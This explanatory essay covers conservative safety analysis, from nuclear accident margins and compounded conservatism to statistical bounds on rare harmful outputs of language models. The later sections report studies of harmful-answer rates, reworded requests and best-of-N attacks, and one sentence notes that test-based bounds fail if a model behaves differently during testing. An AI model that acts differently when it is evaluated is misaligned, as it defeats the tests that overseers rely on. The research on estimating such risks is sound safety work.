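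The safety benefits included more freedom to arrange the fuel, which could let an operator reduce the neutron bombardment that makes the reactor vessel brittle, and possibly more time for emergency diesel generators to start. But an operator could also use the new margin to justify less emergency cooling equipment. The Commission concluded that the net effect would differ from plant to plant.

Asselstine also worried that higher power would put more radioactive material in the core. The Commission answered that a 5% increase in power would add less than 5% to the material available for release, and that the added risk fell within the uncertainty of existing risk estimates. The second argument is weak by itself, because even a large increase can fall within the uncertainty of a very uncertain estimate. The more convincing argument is that a large break was already very improbable, so the choice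 of method made little difference to the public.

Operators were slow to switch, and in 1999 most evaluations still used Appendix K (NRC, 1999). An operator that did not need more margin had little reason to pay for a realistic model, and the Commission had agreed to accept the old method indefinitely. The Commission later relaxed the old method too. *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000) proposed reducing the 2% allowance on reactor power to make small power increases possible. For example, an operator that could show its instruments were accurate to 0.6% could raise its licensed power by about 1.4% and still analyse the accident at the same assumed power as before.

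### The four options in SSG-2

The American rule gives operators two routes, but intermediate options exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described four options in 2009 in a guide known as SSG-2, which it revised in 2019 as *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. Dusic, Dutton, Glaeser and colleagues explained the 2009 options in an article that the American Nuclear Society (ANS) published in 2014. The table covers the three options that the guide developed.

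| | Computer model | Initial and boundary conditions | Which safety systems work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative assumption |
| Option 2 | Realistic | Conservative | Conservative assumption |
| Option 3 | Realistic | Realistic, with uncertainties | Conservative assumption |

Initial and boundary conditions are facts about the plant, such as its power when the pipe breaks and the temperature of the emergency water. Appendix K is close to option 1. Option 3 is best estimate plus uncertainty, although an American operator that uses the 1988 route and keeps many inputs at their bounds is closer to option 2. Option 2 was often used worldwide, probably because it lets operators benefit from better physics without having to specify a probability distribution for every input.

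Option 4 combines this kind of analysis with probabilities. The analyst works out how likely each combination of safety equipment is to be available, whereas under the other three options the analyst assumes that some of it is unavailable. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each independently fails to start one time in a hundred. Under a single-failure rule, the analyst always assumes that one pump has failed. This is pessimistic about 98% of the time, because both pumps work, but it leaves out the one case in 10,000 in which both fail. Dusic and colleagues regarded option 4 as a research option and expected it to remain one for some time.

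### Why 59 runs?

Option 3 requires a high percentile of the peak temperature, but a detailed reactor code can be too slow to run thousands of times, so analysts often use a result from the statistician Samuel Wilks that needs only 59 runs. For each run, they randomly draw a value for every uncertain input from its distribution, and the code calculates a peak temperature.

Let *Q* be the unknown 95th percentile of those temperatures.

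- One run has a 0.95 chance of falling below *Q*.
- If the runs are independent, the chance that all *N* of them fall below *Q* is 0.95^*N*.
- The chance that the largest result is above *Q* is therefore 1 − 0.95^*N*.

With 58 runs this chance is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. So an analyst who takes the largest of 59 results has at least 95% confidence that it exceeds the 95th percentile. Engineers call this a 95/95 value. The shape of the distribution does not matter, and neither does the number of uncertain inputs, which is why the method is so popular. (Similar arithmetic gives a bound on a failure rate from tests in which nothing failed.)

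One of the two 95s is the percentage of possible outcomes that should lie below the reported value. The other is the reliability of the procedure, which gives too low a value in about one set of runs in twenty.

The formula covers only random variation among the inputs. If the code predicts too much cooling, as the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation could, all 59 runs contain the same error and the largest result will be too low. The same happens if an analyst gives an input too narrow a range. The result also leaves out any sequence of events that nobody put into the calculation. More runs would not fix these problems. The only remedies are experiments like those at LOFT and a wider search for possible accidents.

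### What happens when someone repeats the 59 runs?

Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, objected that another set of runs can give a noticeably different limit. They drew 58 values from a lognormal distribution with a 95th percentile of 27.7, and the largest was 45. In 1,000 more sets of the same size, the largest value ranged from 22.6 to 132 and exceeded the original 45 in 224 sets.

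The formula had worked, since 949 of the 1,000 sets had a largest value above the true 95th percentile, against 950 expected. The count of 224 was low, because on average half of all repeated sets will have a higher maximum than the first. Any set is as likely as any other to contain the higher maximum. Pál and Makai were troubled that the safety margin depended so much on luck.

Their example shows how this could affect a licence. If the safety limit were 40, about 99.1% of outcomes would be acceptable, so the plant would easily meet a 95% standard. But about 40% of the time, a set of 59 runs would include at least one value above the limit, and the plant would fail.

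Letting an operator try again after an unfair failure would create a worse problem, because a plant that ought to fail would get more chances to pass. A plant that exceeds its limit in slightly more than 5% of outcomes ought to fail, and it has about a 5% chance of passing on one set of 59 runs. If the operator could run five sets and submit the most favourable, the chance would rise to about 22%. The 95% confidence applies only if the operator decides on the number of runs in advance and reports every set.

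Pál and Makai preferred a sign test, in which the analyst counts how many runs stay below the limit. According to their table, 99 out of 100 runs below the limit would be enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are acceptable. The conclusion then depends less on a single extreme run, but the count also varies by chance. If all of 59 runs stay below the limit, the sign test and Wilks's formula give the same result.

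Other analysts have defended the formula. A team at Sandia National Laboratories verified it analytically and statistically in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*. In *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method*, Korean analysts compared it with a fuller simulation of a large pipe break and found it reliable for the 95th percentile. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reaches a similar conclusion even when the code is imperfect. These results answer the charge that the method is unsafe, but the limit still varies from one set of runs to the next.

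The more common practical complaint is that the limit is too high. The largest of 59 results lies, on average, at about the 98th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the limit on a case with a true 95th percentile of 1.645 and got 2.313, an error of 41%. Those numbers appear to be standard deviations above the mean. For a reactor with a mean peak temperature of 1,600°F and a standard deviation of 100°F, the same error would be 67°F, or 4% of the temperature.

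An operator can reduce both the excess and the scatter by doing more runs. With 93 runs the second-largest result is a 95/95 value, and with 124 runs the third-largest is, so a single extreme result has less effect.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

A loss-of-coolant calculation shows whether a plant would survive a chosen accident, but not how often such accidents happen or which of them matter most. The NRC addressed those questions in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which became the model for later probabilistic risk assessments of reactors. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with an event such as a broken pipe and branches according to whether each safety system works. They use fault trees to estimate how likely each system is to fail. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding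 up the sequences gives the total risk.

The Safety Directors Forum advises using realistic inputs for these estimates so that people can compare accidents. Suppose a small pipe break happens once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000. Small breaks would damage one core in a million years. If a large break happens once in 100,000 years and cooling then fails one time in 100, large breaks would damage one core in 10 million years, a tenth as often as small ones. But if a cautious analyst assumes that cooling fails half the time after a large break, the estimate rises to one damaged core in 200,000 years, and large breaks would appear to damage the core five times as often as small ones. The owner might then spend money on the large pipes even though small breaks are the greater risk.

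The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant. Coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned for more realistic models of small breaks. Its 1989 guide notes that the risk from these accidents depends much more on whether equipment works and operators recognize what is happening than on errors in the temperature calculation. Realistic calculations also help in writing better instructions for operators, who could be misled by a pessimistic prediction of how an accident would unfold.

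Regulators require a reactor to meet fixed limits in a set of prescribed accidents, under conservative assumptions about equipment, however small its estimated risk. They use risk assessment to find weak points and to judge how much a change in the rules would matter. In 1988 the Commission used risk estimates to justify accepting either conservative or best-estimate calculations for large breaks, but it kept the 2,200°F limit and the single-failure assumption. NRC staff later worked on a voluntary alternative to the reliability requirements in 10 CFR 50.46 that would draw on risk estimates. This would bring probabilities into the equipment assumptions that options 1 to 3 leave conservative.

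## What happens when several conservative values are multiplied?

With best estimate plus uncertainty, the analyst allows for uncertainty once, in the final result. Many analysts instead allow for it in every input and then multiply the inputs. In an example from the Safety Directors Forum, the dose from airborne material depends on the inventory, the fraction that escapes and how much of that the filters remove. If an analyst makes each input ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best-estimate dose. The Forum expects most safety case professionals to find that too conservative.

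### Why the excess grows so fast

Suppose a dose is the product of *n* independent factors. Each is lognormal with the same spread *s*, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. The logarithm of the dose is the sum of the logarithms of the factors. Variances of independent quantities add, so this sum has a variance of *n* × *s*² and a standard deviation of *s* × √*n*. As multiples of the median dose,

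- the product of the factors' 95th percentiles is exp(1.645 × *n* × *s*),
- the true 95th percentile of the dose is exp(1.645 × *s* × √*n*).

With two or more factors the first figure is always larger, because independent factors seldom all take high values in the same accident.

If the best estimate in the Forum's example is the median and the tenfold value is the 95th percentile, then *s* is ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40. The table gives doses as multiples of the median dose.

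| Number of factors | Product of 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Percentile the analyst has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95th |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 99.0th |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 99.8th |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | 99.99th |

Multiplying three conservative factors gave the analyst a dose 18.5 times the true 95th percentile. About one accident in 460 would exceed that dose, rather than the one in 20 the analyst intended.

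The example looks worse if the best estimates are means, the kind of average the Forum recommends. The 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is at most 3.9 times its mean, however wide the spread. A value ten times the mean is therefore above the 95th percentile (at the 98.4th or higher), so each such value is already too high before the analyst multiplies them.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) gives the general result that multiplying several independent inputs, each set at the same upper percentile, produces an estimate at a higher percentile than any of them. The size of the gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainty, and the percentile chosen.

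*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two measures of the excess. One is the ratio of the calculated value to the true value at the intended percentile, which is 18.5 in the three-factor example. The other is the percentile that the calculated value reaches, which is 99.8. The two can give very different impressions of how large the excess is. If each factor's 95th percentile were only 1.2 times its median, the calculated dose would still fall at the 99.8th percentile but would be only 26% above the true 95th percentile, an excess few people would object to.

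Cullen also worked through five published simulations and found that the excess was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. One reason it can be small is that most of the uncertainty comes from one input, which leaves little to compound. Suppose one factor has a 95th percentile ten times its median and the other two have 95th percentiles only 1.5 times theirs. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 22.5 times the median of the product, but the product's true 95th percentile is about 10.7 times its median, so the result is too high by a factor of about two.

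The gap between conservative and best estimates is partly intended, but it can be large. Modarres, Krahn and O'Brien (2021) applied a probabilistic method to two case studies of nonreactor nuclear facilities and found that conservative estimates could exceed best estimates by a factor of ten or more.

The US Environmental Protection Agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed at a contaminated site should face a cancer risk above its goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the Agency's guidance then specified methods and exposure factors that together would make clean-ups protect people far more than this policy required. Stricter protection might have been a reasonable choice, but here it resulted from multiplying conservative values rather than from a policy decision.

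### Using means for most of the inputs

In *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, Jamali (2015) calculated the consequences of a fictitious accident and found that the 95th percentile differed greatly from the result of setting every input to its upper bound. He wrote that excess conservatism often grows faster than expert analysts intuitively expect, and that too much of it does not benefit society. Jamali had been a senior technical adviser at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

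He proposed representing each uncertain input by its mean. If the factors are independent, the product of their means equals the mean of their product, whatever their distributions, so multiplying them does not compound conservatism. The mean also moves to a higher percentile as uncertainty grows, from about the 66th to about the 80th in the two versions of the worker's dose.

Design basis analysis requires a conservative result, and a mean is lower than the 95th percentile in most cases. In a 2014 bulletin for the Administration, Jamali suggested using means for nearly all the inputs and bounding values for one or two, which should give a result comparable to the true 95th percentile. The Safety Directors Forum adapted this advice because some calculations combine only a few inputs. It recommends using conservative values at about the 95th percentile for typically two inputs and means for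 the rest.

The table shows how the rule performs on independent lognormal factors, with results again in multiples of the median dose. A "factor of 3" has a 95th percentile three times its median.

| Inputs | Three factors of 3 | Five factors of 3 | Three factors of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at their means | 2.0 | 3.1 | 19 |
| One bounding, the rest means | 4.7 | 7.3 | 71 |
| Two bounding, the rest means | 11 | 18 | 266 |
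| All bounding | 27 | 243 | 1,000 |
| **True 95th percentile** | **6.7** | **12** | **54** |

For moderately uncertain inputs, the true value lies between the results for one and two bounding inputs. The Forum's choice of two is conservative in every column. Its result is too high by less than a factor of two in the first two columns and by a factor of five in the last, where one bounding input is already enough. An analyst would therefore do better to check the spread of the inputs than to apply the rule automatically.

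The Forum also suggests looking hard for excessive caution when a worker's calculated dose is 20–40 mSv, just above the threshold for design basis analysis, because removing it there makes the most practical difference. But an analyst who looks only there will remove excessive caution from inconvenient results and miss both excessive and insufficient caution in the others. The Forum's broader advice is to check every document for both kinds of error, which avoids this problem.

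### Simulation, and what to do without distributions

An analyst who has a distribution for every input doesn't need such a rule. The analyst can draw random inputs as in the 59-run method, but because multiplication is so fast, a computer can do thousands of runs instead of 59. The analyst can then take the 95th percentile directly from the results.

The difficulty is finding the distributions. When data are scarce, analysts often choose a standard one, such as a uniform or triangular distribution. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, argue that this has "more in common with wishful thinking than it does with scientific deduction". A uniform distribution implies that all values in a range are equally likely, which is a much stronger claim than saying we don't know how likely they are.

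Their alternative is to calculate with every distribution that fits the known facts. Suppose an analyst knows only that a release fraction lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.01. Its 95th percentile cannot exceed 0.2, because 5% of the probability at any higher value would by itself raise the mean above 0.01. Multiplying the inputs with such limits gives a range for the final percentile. If the model and the input limits are correct, the true percentile must lie within that range.

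The range can be wide, but Ferson and colleagues do not think it is as excessive as the results of many worst-case analyses. The method accounts for how improbable the extreme combinations are. An analyst who sets every input at its worst value loses that information.

### If the factors are not independent

The case against multiplying bounds depends heavily on the inputs being independent. A hotter fire, for example, might damage more drums, release a larger fraction of their contents and harm the filters, so the damage ratio, release fraction and leak path factor would all tend to be high in the same accident. Inputs can also be wrong together if analysts derive them from the same poor data.

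In the extreme case, all the factors rise and fall together perfectly, so whenever one is at its 95th percentile, the others are too. The product of their 95th percentiles is then exactly the 95th percentile of the product. *Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) gives a short proof for the sum of two losses ("value at risk" is the financial term for a percentile of loss). The same proof covers a product, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

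The next table covers the intermediate cases for three factors of ten. The correlation is between the logarithms of each pair of factors, which the calculation assumes are jointly normal.

| Correlation | True 95th percentile | True mean | Percentile of the analyst's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 19 | 99.8th |
| 0.2 | 112 | 61 | 99.2th |
| 0.5 | 282 | 357 | 97.8th |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 6,800 | 95th |

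If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the product of the three bounds exceeds the true 95th percentile by a factor of about 3.6 rather than 18.5. But the remedies then give estimates that are too low. One bounding input and two means still give 71, a quarter of the true 95th percentile, and the product of the three means is still 19, while the true mean is 357. So an analyst who replaces bounds with means without checking whether the inputs are correlated can turn an estimate that was too high into one that is far too low.

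*VaR-Efficient Portfolios for a Class of Super- and Sub-Exponentially Decaying Assets Return* points out that a percentile calculated by assuming perfect correlation is not an upper bound in general. Two factors of ten give a combined factor of 26 if they are independent and 100 if they rise together perfectly. But suppose they always enter their top 5% together, and within that group the highest values of one go with the lowest values of the other. Then no accident in the worst 5% is mild, and the 95th percentile of the product can reach about 242. This is the product of the two 97.5th percentiles, and the highest value that the method of Ferson and colleagues allows if nothing is known about how the factors are related.

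An example from banking suggests that extreme outcomes can coincide even when correlation is low. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, whose defaults have a correlation of less than 0.1. If a once-in-a-thousand-years event has not yet shown up in the record, the worst-case 99.9th percentile of defaults is 50 times the usual one. That figure does not carry over to a dose, because defaults are added and the factors in a dose are multiplied, but a low correlation is weak evidence of safety in either calculation. A 2004 review from Sandia National Laboratories covers bounding methods for incomplete information about dependence, as well as "pervasive and dangerous myths" on the subject.

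This does not justify multiplying bounds, but analysts do need a reason for assuming that the inputs are independent. If the same conditions drive all three inputs, a factor of 1,000 may be less absurd than it looks.

### When the mean is higher than the bound

In the last two rows of the table above, the true mean is higher than the true 95th percentile. This happens with any lognormal quantity whose spread is large enough that *s*²/2 is greater than 1.645 × *s*, which means *s* is above 3.29. When *s* is 3.29, the 95th percentile is 224 times the median.

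A single input is rarely uncertain enough for its mean to exceed its 95th percentile, but a product of several inputs can be. Six independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten, are enough. Estimates of losses from AI systems may also multiply several poorly known factors. Replacing a 95th percentile with a mean would then raise the estimate, although people usually expect a "best estimate" to be lower.

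In such cases, the mean also depends very heavily on rare large values. When *s* is 3.29, the worst 5% of outcomes contribute 95% of the mean, so it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. Jamali reports that his results are not sensitive to the choice of distribution. That may hold for the moderate spreads common in nuclear inputs, but it is not a safe assumption for a mean that comes almost entirely from outcomes too rare to observe.

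### What excessive caution leads to

Multiplying conservative values could easily explain why one UK licensee's worst-case internal doses were about 200 times its best estimates. Five inputs, each 2.9 times its best estimate, would be enough. The Safety Directors Forum lists a dozen elements in a typical calculation of an off-site release, many of them cautious by an unknown amount. The licensee's best estimate was itself cautious, so its worst case exceeded a realistic dose by an even larger factor.

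At another site, analysts overestimated the dose rate from nuclear fuel on a ramp. The site therefore installed an interlock to keep the door to the area shut when it detected gamma radiation. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the radiation was too weak to trip it or to concern the operators. The Forum warns that episodes like this can discredit the whole safety case process.

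A single pessimistic value can cause problems even when it isn't multiplied by others. Extra cooling coils are conservative only if the danger is overheating, and the tank that had too many of them got too cold.

Caution can also build up through yes-or-no assumptions. In another of the Forum's examples, a ventilation system cooled a store of self-heating radioactive packages. Safety assessors asked specialists whether the packages would release material if the ventilation failed. The specialists said they could not prove that there would be no release, so the assessors assumed there would be one. They concluded that the store needed another fan with its own electricity supply and a backup generator, and that the risk would be uncomfortably high even then.

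When they went back to the specialists, they learned that the first analysis had ignored heat loss by conduction, had assumed that nobody would ever restore the cooling, and had not examined in detail how hot the packages must get before they release anything. A fuller analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur. A percentile would not have exposed the problem, because nobody had entered these assumptions into the calculation as uncertain numbers.

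Overestimating a hazard can make people less safe. Extra safety equipment needs inspection and maintenance, and the workers who do it may receive significant real doses to prevent an accident that is less serious than the analysis suggests. A complicated safety case can also delay decommissioning, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. At one store of radioactive packages, planners thought they needed a robot to move the packages because they had looked at the one with the highest dose rate, but workers' average doses depend on the mean dose rate. Analysts reviewed the whole distribution and showed that people could safely move the packages by hand, which let the site improve its security much sooner.

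Excess caution can also hide underestimates. The Forum has seen people cite the same conservatism in response to successive newly discovered problems, until none of it was left. If a calculated dose is 18.5 times the true 95th percentile, it still bounds that percentile after two mistakes that each triple the real dose. A third would make the real 95th percentile 27 times what it was, and the calculated dose would no longer bound it.

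## How can a bound be set from few observations or none?

The calculations in the last section started from a mean or a percentile for each input. An analyst assessing an AI system may instead have only a set of tests in which nothing went wrong, or no record of the harm at all. The analyst can still set a bound, but with less data the bound depends more on assumptions. The methods below range from one that needs thousands of tests to one that needs no observations of harm, only a reason to think the harm cannot exceed some size.

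### Tests in which nothing failed

Suppose a system passes *N* independent tests, each with the same unknown chance *p* of failure. The chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^*N*. An analyst who wants 95% confidence can rule out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%, because such a clean record would then have been unlikely. The bound is the *p* that makes it exactly 5%:

- (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05
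- *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*N*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The arithmetic is the same as in Wilks's formula, so 59 tests without a failure give a bound of 5%.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
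| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

To support a claim of one failure in 100 million uses, a developer would need 300 million tests with no failures.

A small sample can still support a modest claim. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none whose central claim had been independently verified. He gives an upper limit of 27.8% for the share of all such papers that have been. The rule of three gives 30%, and solving the equation exactly gives 26%. Whichever formula he used, the limit is low enough to conclude that independent verification is not common.

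The rule fails if the tests are not independent, since a thousand rewordings of one question may amount to only a few separate tests. It also fails if real users ask different things than the testers do, if the testers don't recognize some failures, or if the model behaves differently during testing. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited.

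A request that gets a safe answer once can also get a harmful one later, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

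The estimated risk also depended on how a request was worded. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering one request harmfully, but the estimate rose to 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Testing only the original wording would have missed nearly all of that risk.

### Adding a few stated beliefs

Analysts usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend only a statement that is consistent with infinitely many priors, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001", an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018).

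Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for cases with few or no observations. The analyst considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the engineer's system then passes 1,000 tests, and the analyst wants to know how confident to be that its failure rate is below some value *b* greater than 0.001. The worst prior has two parts:

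- It puts the favourable 90% of the probability at 0.001, the highest rate the belief allows. Lower rates would make a clean record more likely, so the tests would count for more in the system's favour.
- It puts the other 10% just above *b*. Those rates make the claim false, but they are the hardest of the false ones for tests to detect.

The confidence after the tests is then

0.9 × 0.999^1000 / (0.9 × 0.999^1000 + 0.1 × (1 − *b*)^1000)

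For *b* = 0.003 this is 98.5%, compared with 95% from the rule of three. The one stated belief lowers the 95% bound by about 40%, from 0.30% to about 0.17%, which would allow 175,000 failures in 100 million uses instead of 300,000.

The belief has to be well founded. If the engineer were only 50% confident that the rate was below 0.001, the same calculation would give a bound of 0.39%, which is higher than the rule of three gives. The rule of three, which uses no prior, is therefore not always the more cautious method.

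Passing more tests does not always raise confidence in a claim. Suppose an analyst starts out 90% confident that the rate is below 0.001. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability just below 0.001 and 10% just above it. These rates are too close to distinguish by testing, so confidence stays at 90%. Tests can raise it if the analyst justifies a stronger prior belief, for example that the system may contain no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that uses such a belief. If the analyst were 90% confident that the system could never fail, 1,000 tests without a failure would raise confidence in a rate below 0.001 to at least 96%. That belief may be reasonable for a small program, but it is hard to defend for a language model given the results of Angell and colleagues.

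The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing a prior chosen for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. In the engineer's example, the prior that gives the highest average failure rate after the tests puts the unfavourable 10% at about 0.002. An analyst who reused it to ask whether the rate is below 0.003 would be 100% confident, because that prior contains no higher rate, but the correct worst-case confidence is 98.5%.

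Each further belief that the analyst can justify rules out more priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the prior becomes fully specified. These beliefs often come from expert judgement, and the method cannot correct for an expert's overconfidence.

### Extrapolating from near misses

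Both methods above treat a test as a pass or a fail, and so ignore how close the system came to failing. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, can use that information. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three families of distribution, much as their average tends towards a bell curve. One family has a fixed upper limit, another has a heavy tail, and the third, the Gumbel family, has a tail that thins out roughly exponentially. An analyst who can tell which family applies can fit a curve to the highest observed values and extend it beyond them.

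Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this theory to forecast failures among many more queries than they had tested. They worked with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
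3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/*n* to forecast the highest probability among *n* queries.

A simplified example fits the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its previous size, and the method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

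In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets. The table gives the forecasts' average error in orders of magnitude, next to that of a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to all the negative log probabilities.

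| Forecast | Extreme value method | Lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer among 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the 1.7 and 72% figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

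The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal method. An estimate that is too low about a third of the time is not a conservative bound, so a developer who needed one would have to add a margin.

The researchers chose a fixed sentence because they could calculate its probability without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment, they instead counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They did not study what happens when users ask different kinds of questions after release, or when attackers adapt to the model.

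### Later tests of the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions in the method. The tail must stay close to a straight line as far as the forecast extends, and the test set must include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. In the paper's example, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If those prompts differ in kind from the rest, a line fitted to the rest gives little information about them.

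They tried the method on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, defining the risk as the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. For each of the 11 models, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. This test was harder than the original because Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries.

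Schwarzer and Niekum also found forecasts that were too high. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecast was too high on average for four of five other scores, including the reply's length and toxicity. They suspect that some of these scores have an upper limit, which a straight-line forecast exceeds. The direction of the error depends on the score and the model, so an analyst can't make the method safe by correcting for a known bias.

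The researchers propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts also improved the forecast, but the models could no longer give usable replies and often wrote only asterisks. A gentler method reduced the squared error by a factor of about three and left the replies normal. The researchers point out that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so developers need other measurements too.

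Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the chance of one fixed sentence. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose half the answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Its estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce.

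Using these estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. That is encouraging, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also seem to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both groups.

Attackers can also try the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 samples to forecast how often 1,000 attempts would succeed, with 86% less error than a baseline. The method assumes that the chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well that family describes requests with very low chances of success, about which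 100 samples give little information.

The shape of a tail is especially hard to measure. In the general formula that analysts fit to extreme values, a parameter ξ is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for one with an upper limit. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, added noise to a small language model's inputs and estimated ξ for the toxicity of its replies. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 the difference was only 0.009. The fit to the smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 31,400 prompts per model if the analyst uses the top 5% of scores.

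In the larger sample, the scale of the toxicity score made the tails look very heavy, with estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 for four models. The score was a probability and could not exceed 1, so many high scores were crowded just below that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a limit and used the top 1%, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

### Bounding a distribution of unknown shape

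In the last section, a method from Ferson and colleagues bounded a release fraction without assuming a distribution. The method sets an upper and a lower limit, together called a probability box, on the chance that the quantity falls below each value.

If the analyst knows only a minimum and a maximum, the 95th percentile could be anywhere between them. Knowing the mean narrows the set of possible distributions, as it did for the release fraction. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the chance of reaching a value *x* is at most the mean divided by *x*. A known percentile is even more useful because it fixes one point on the true distribution.

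The analyst can also combine boxes without assuming that the inputs are independent. Suppose each of two inputs exceeds some limit at most 2.5% of the time. Then one or both exceed their limits at most 5% of the time, however the inputs are related. The rest of the time, their product is at most the product of the two limits. The analyst can divide the 5% differently between the inputs and use the split that gives the lowest bound.

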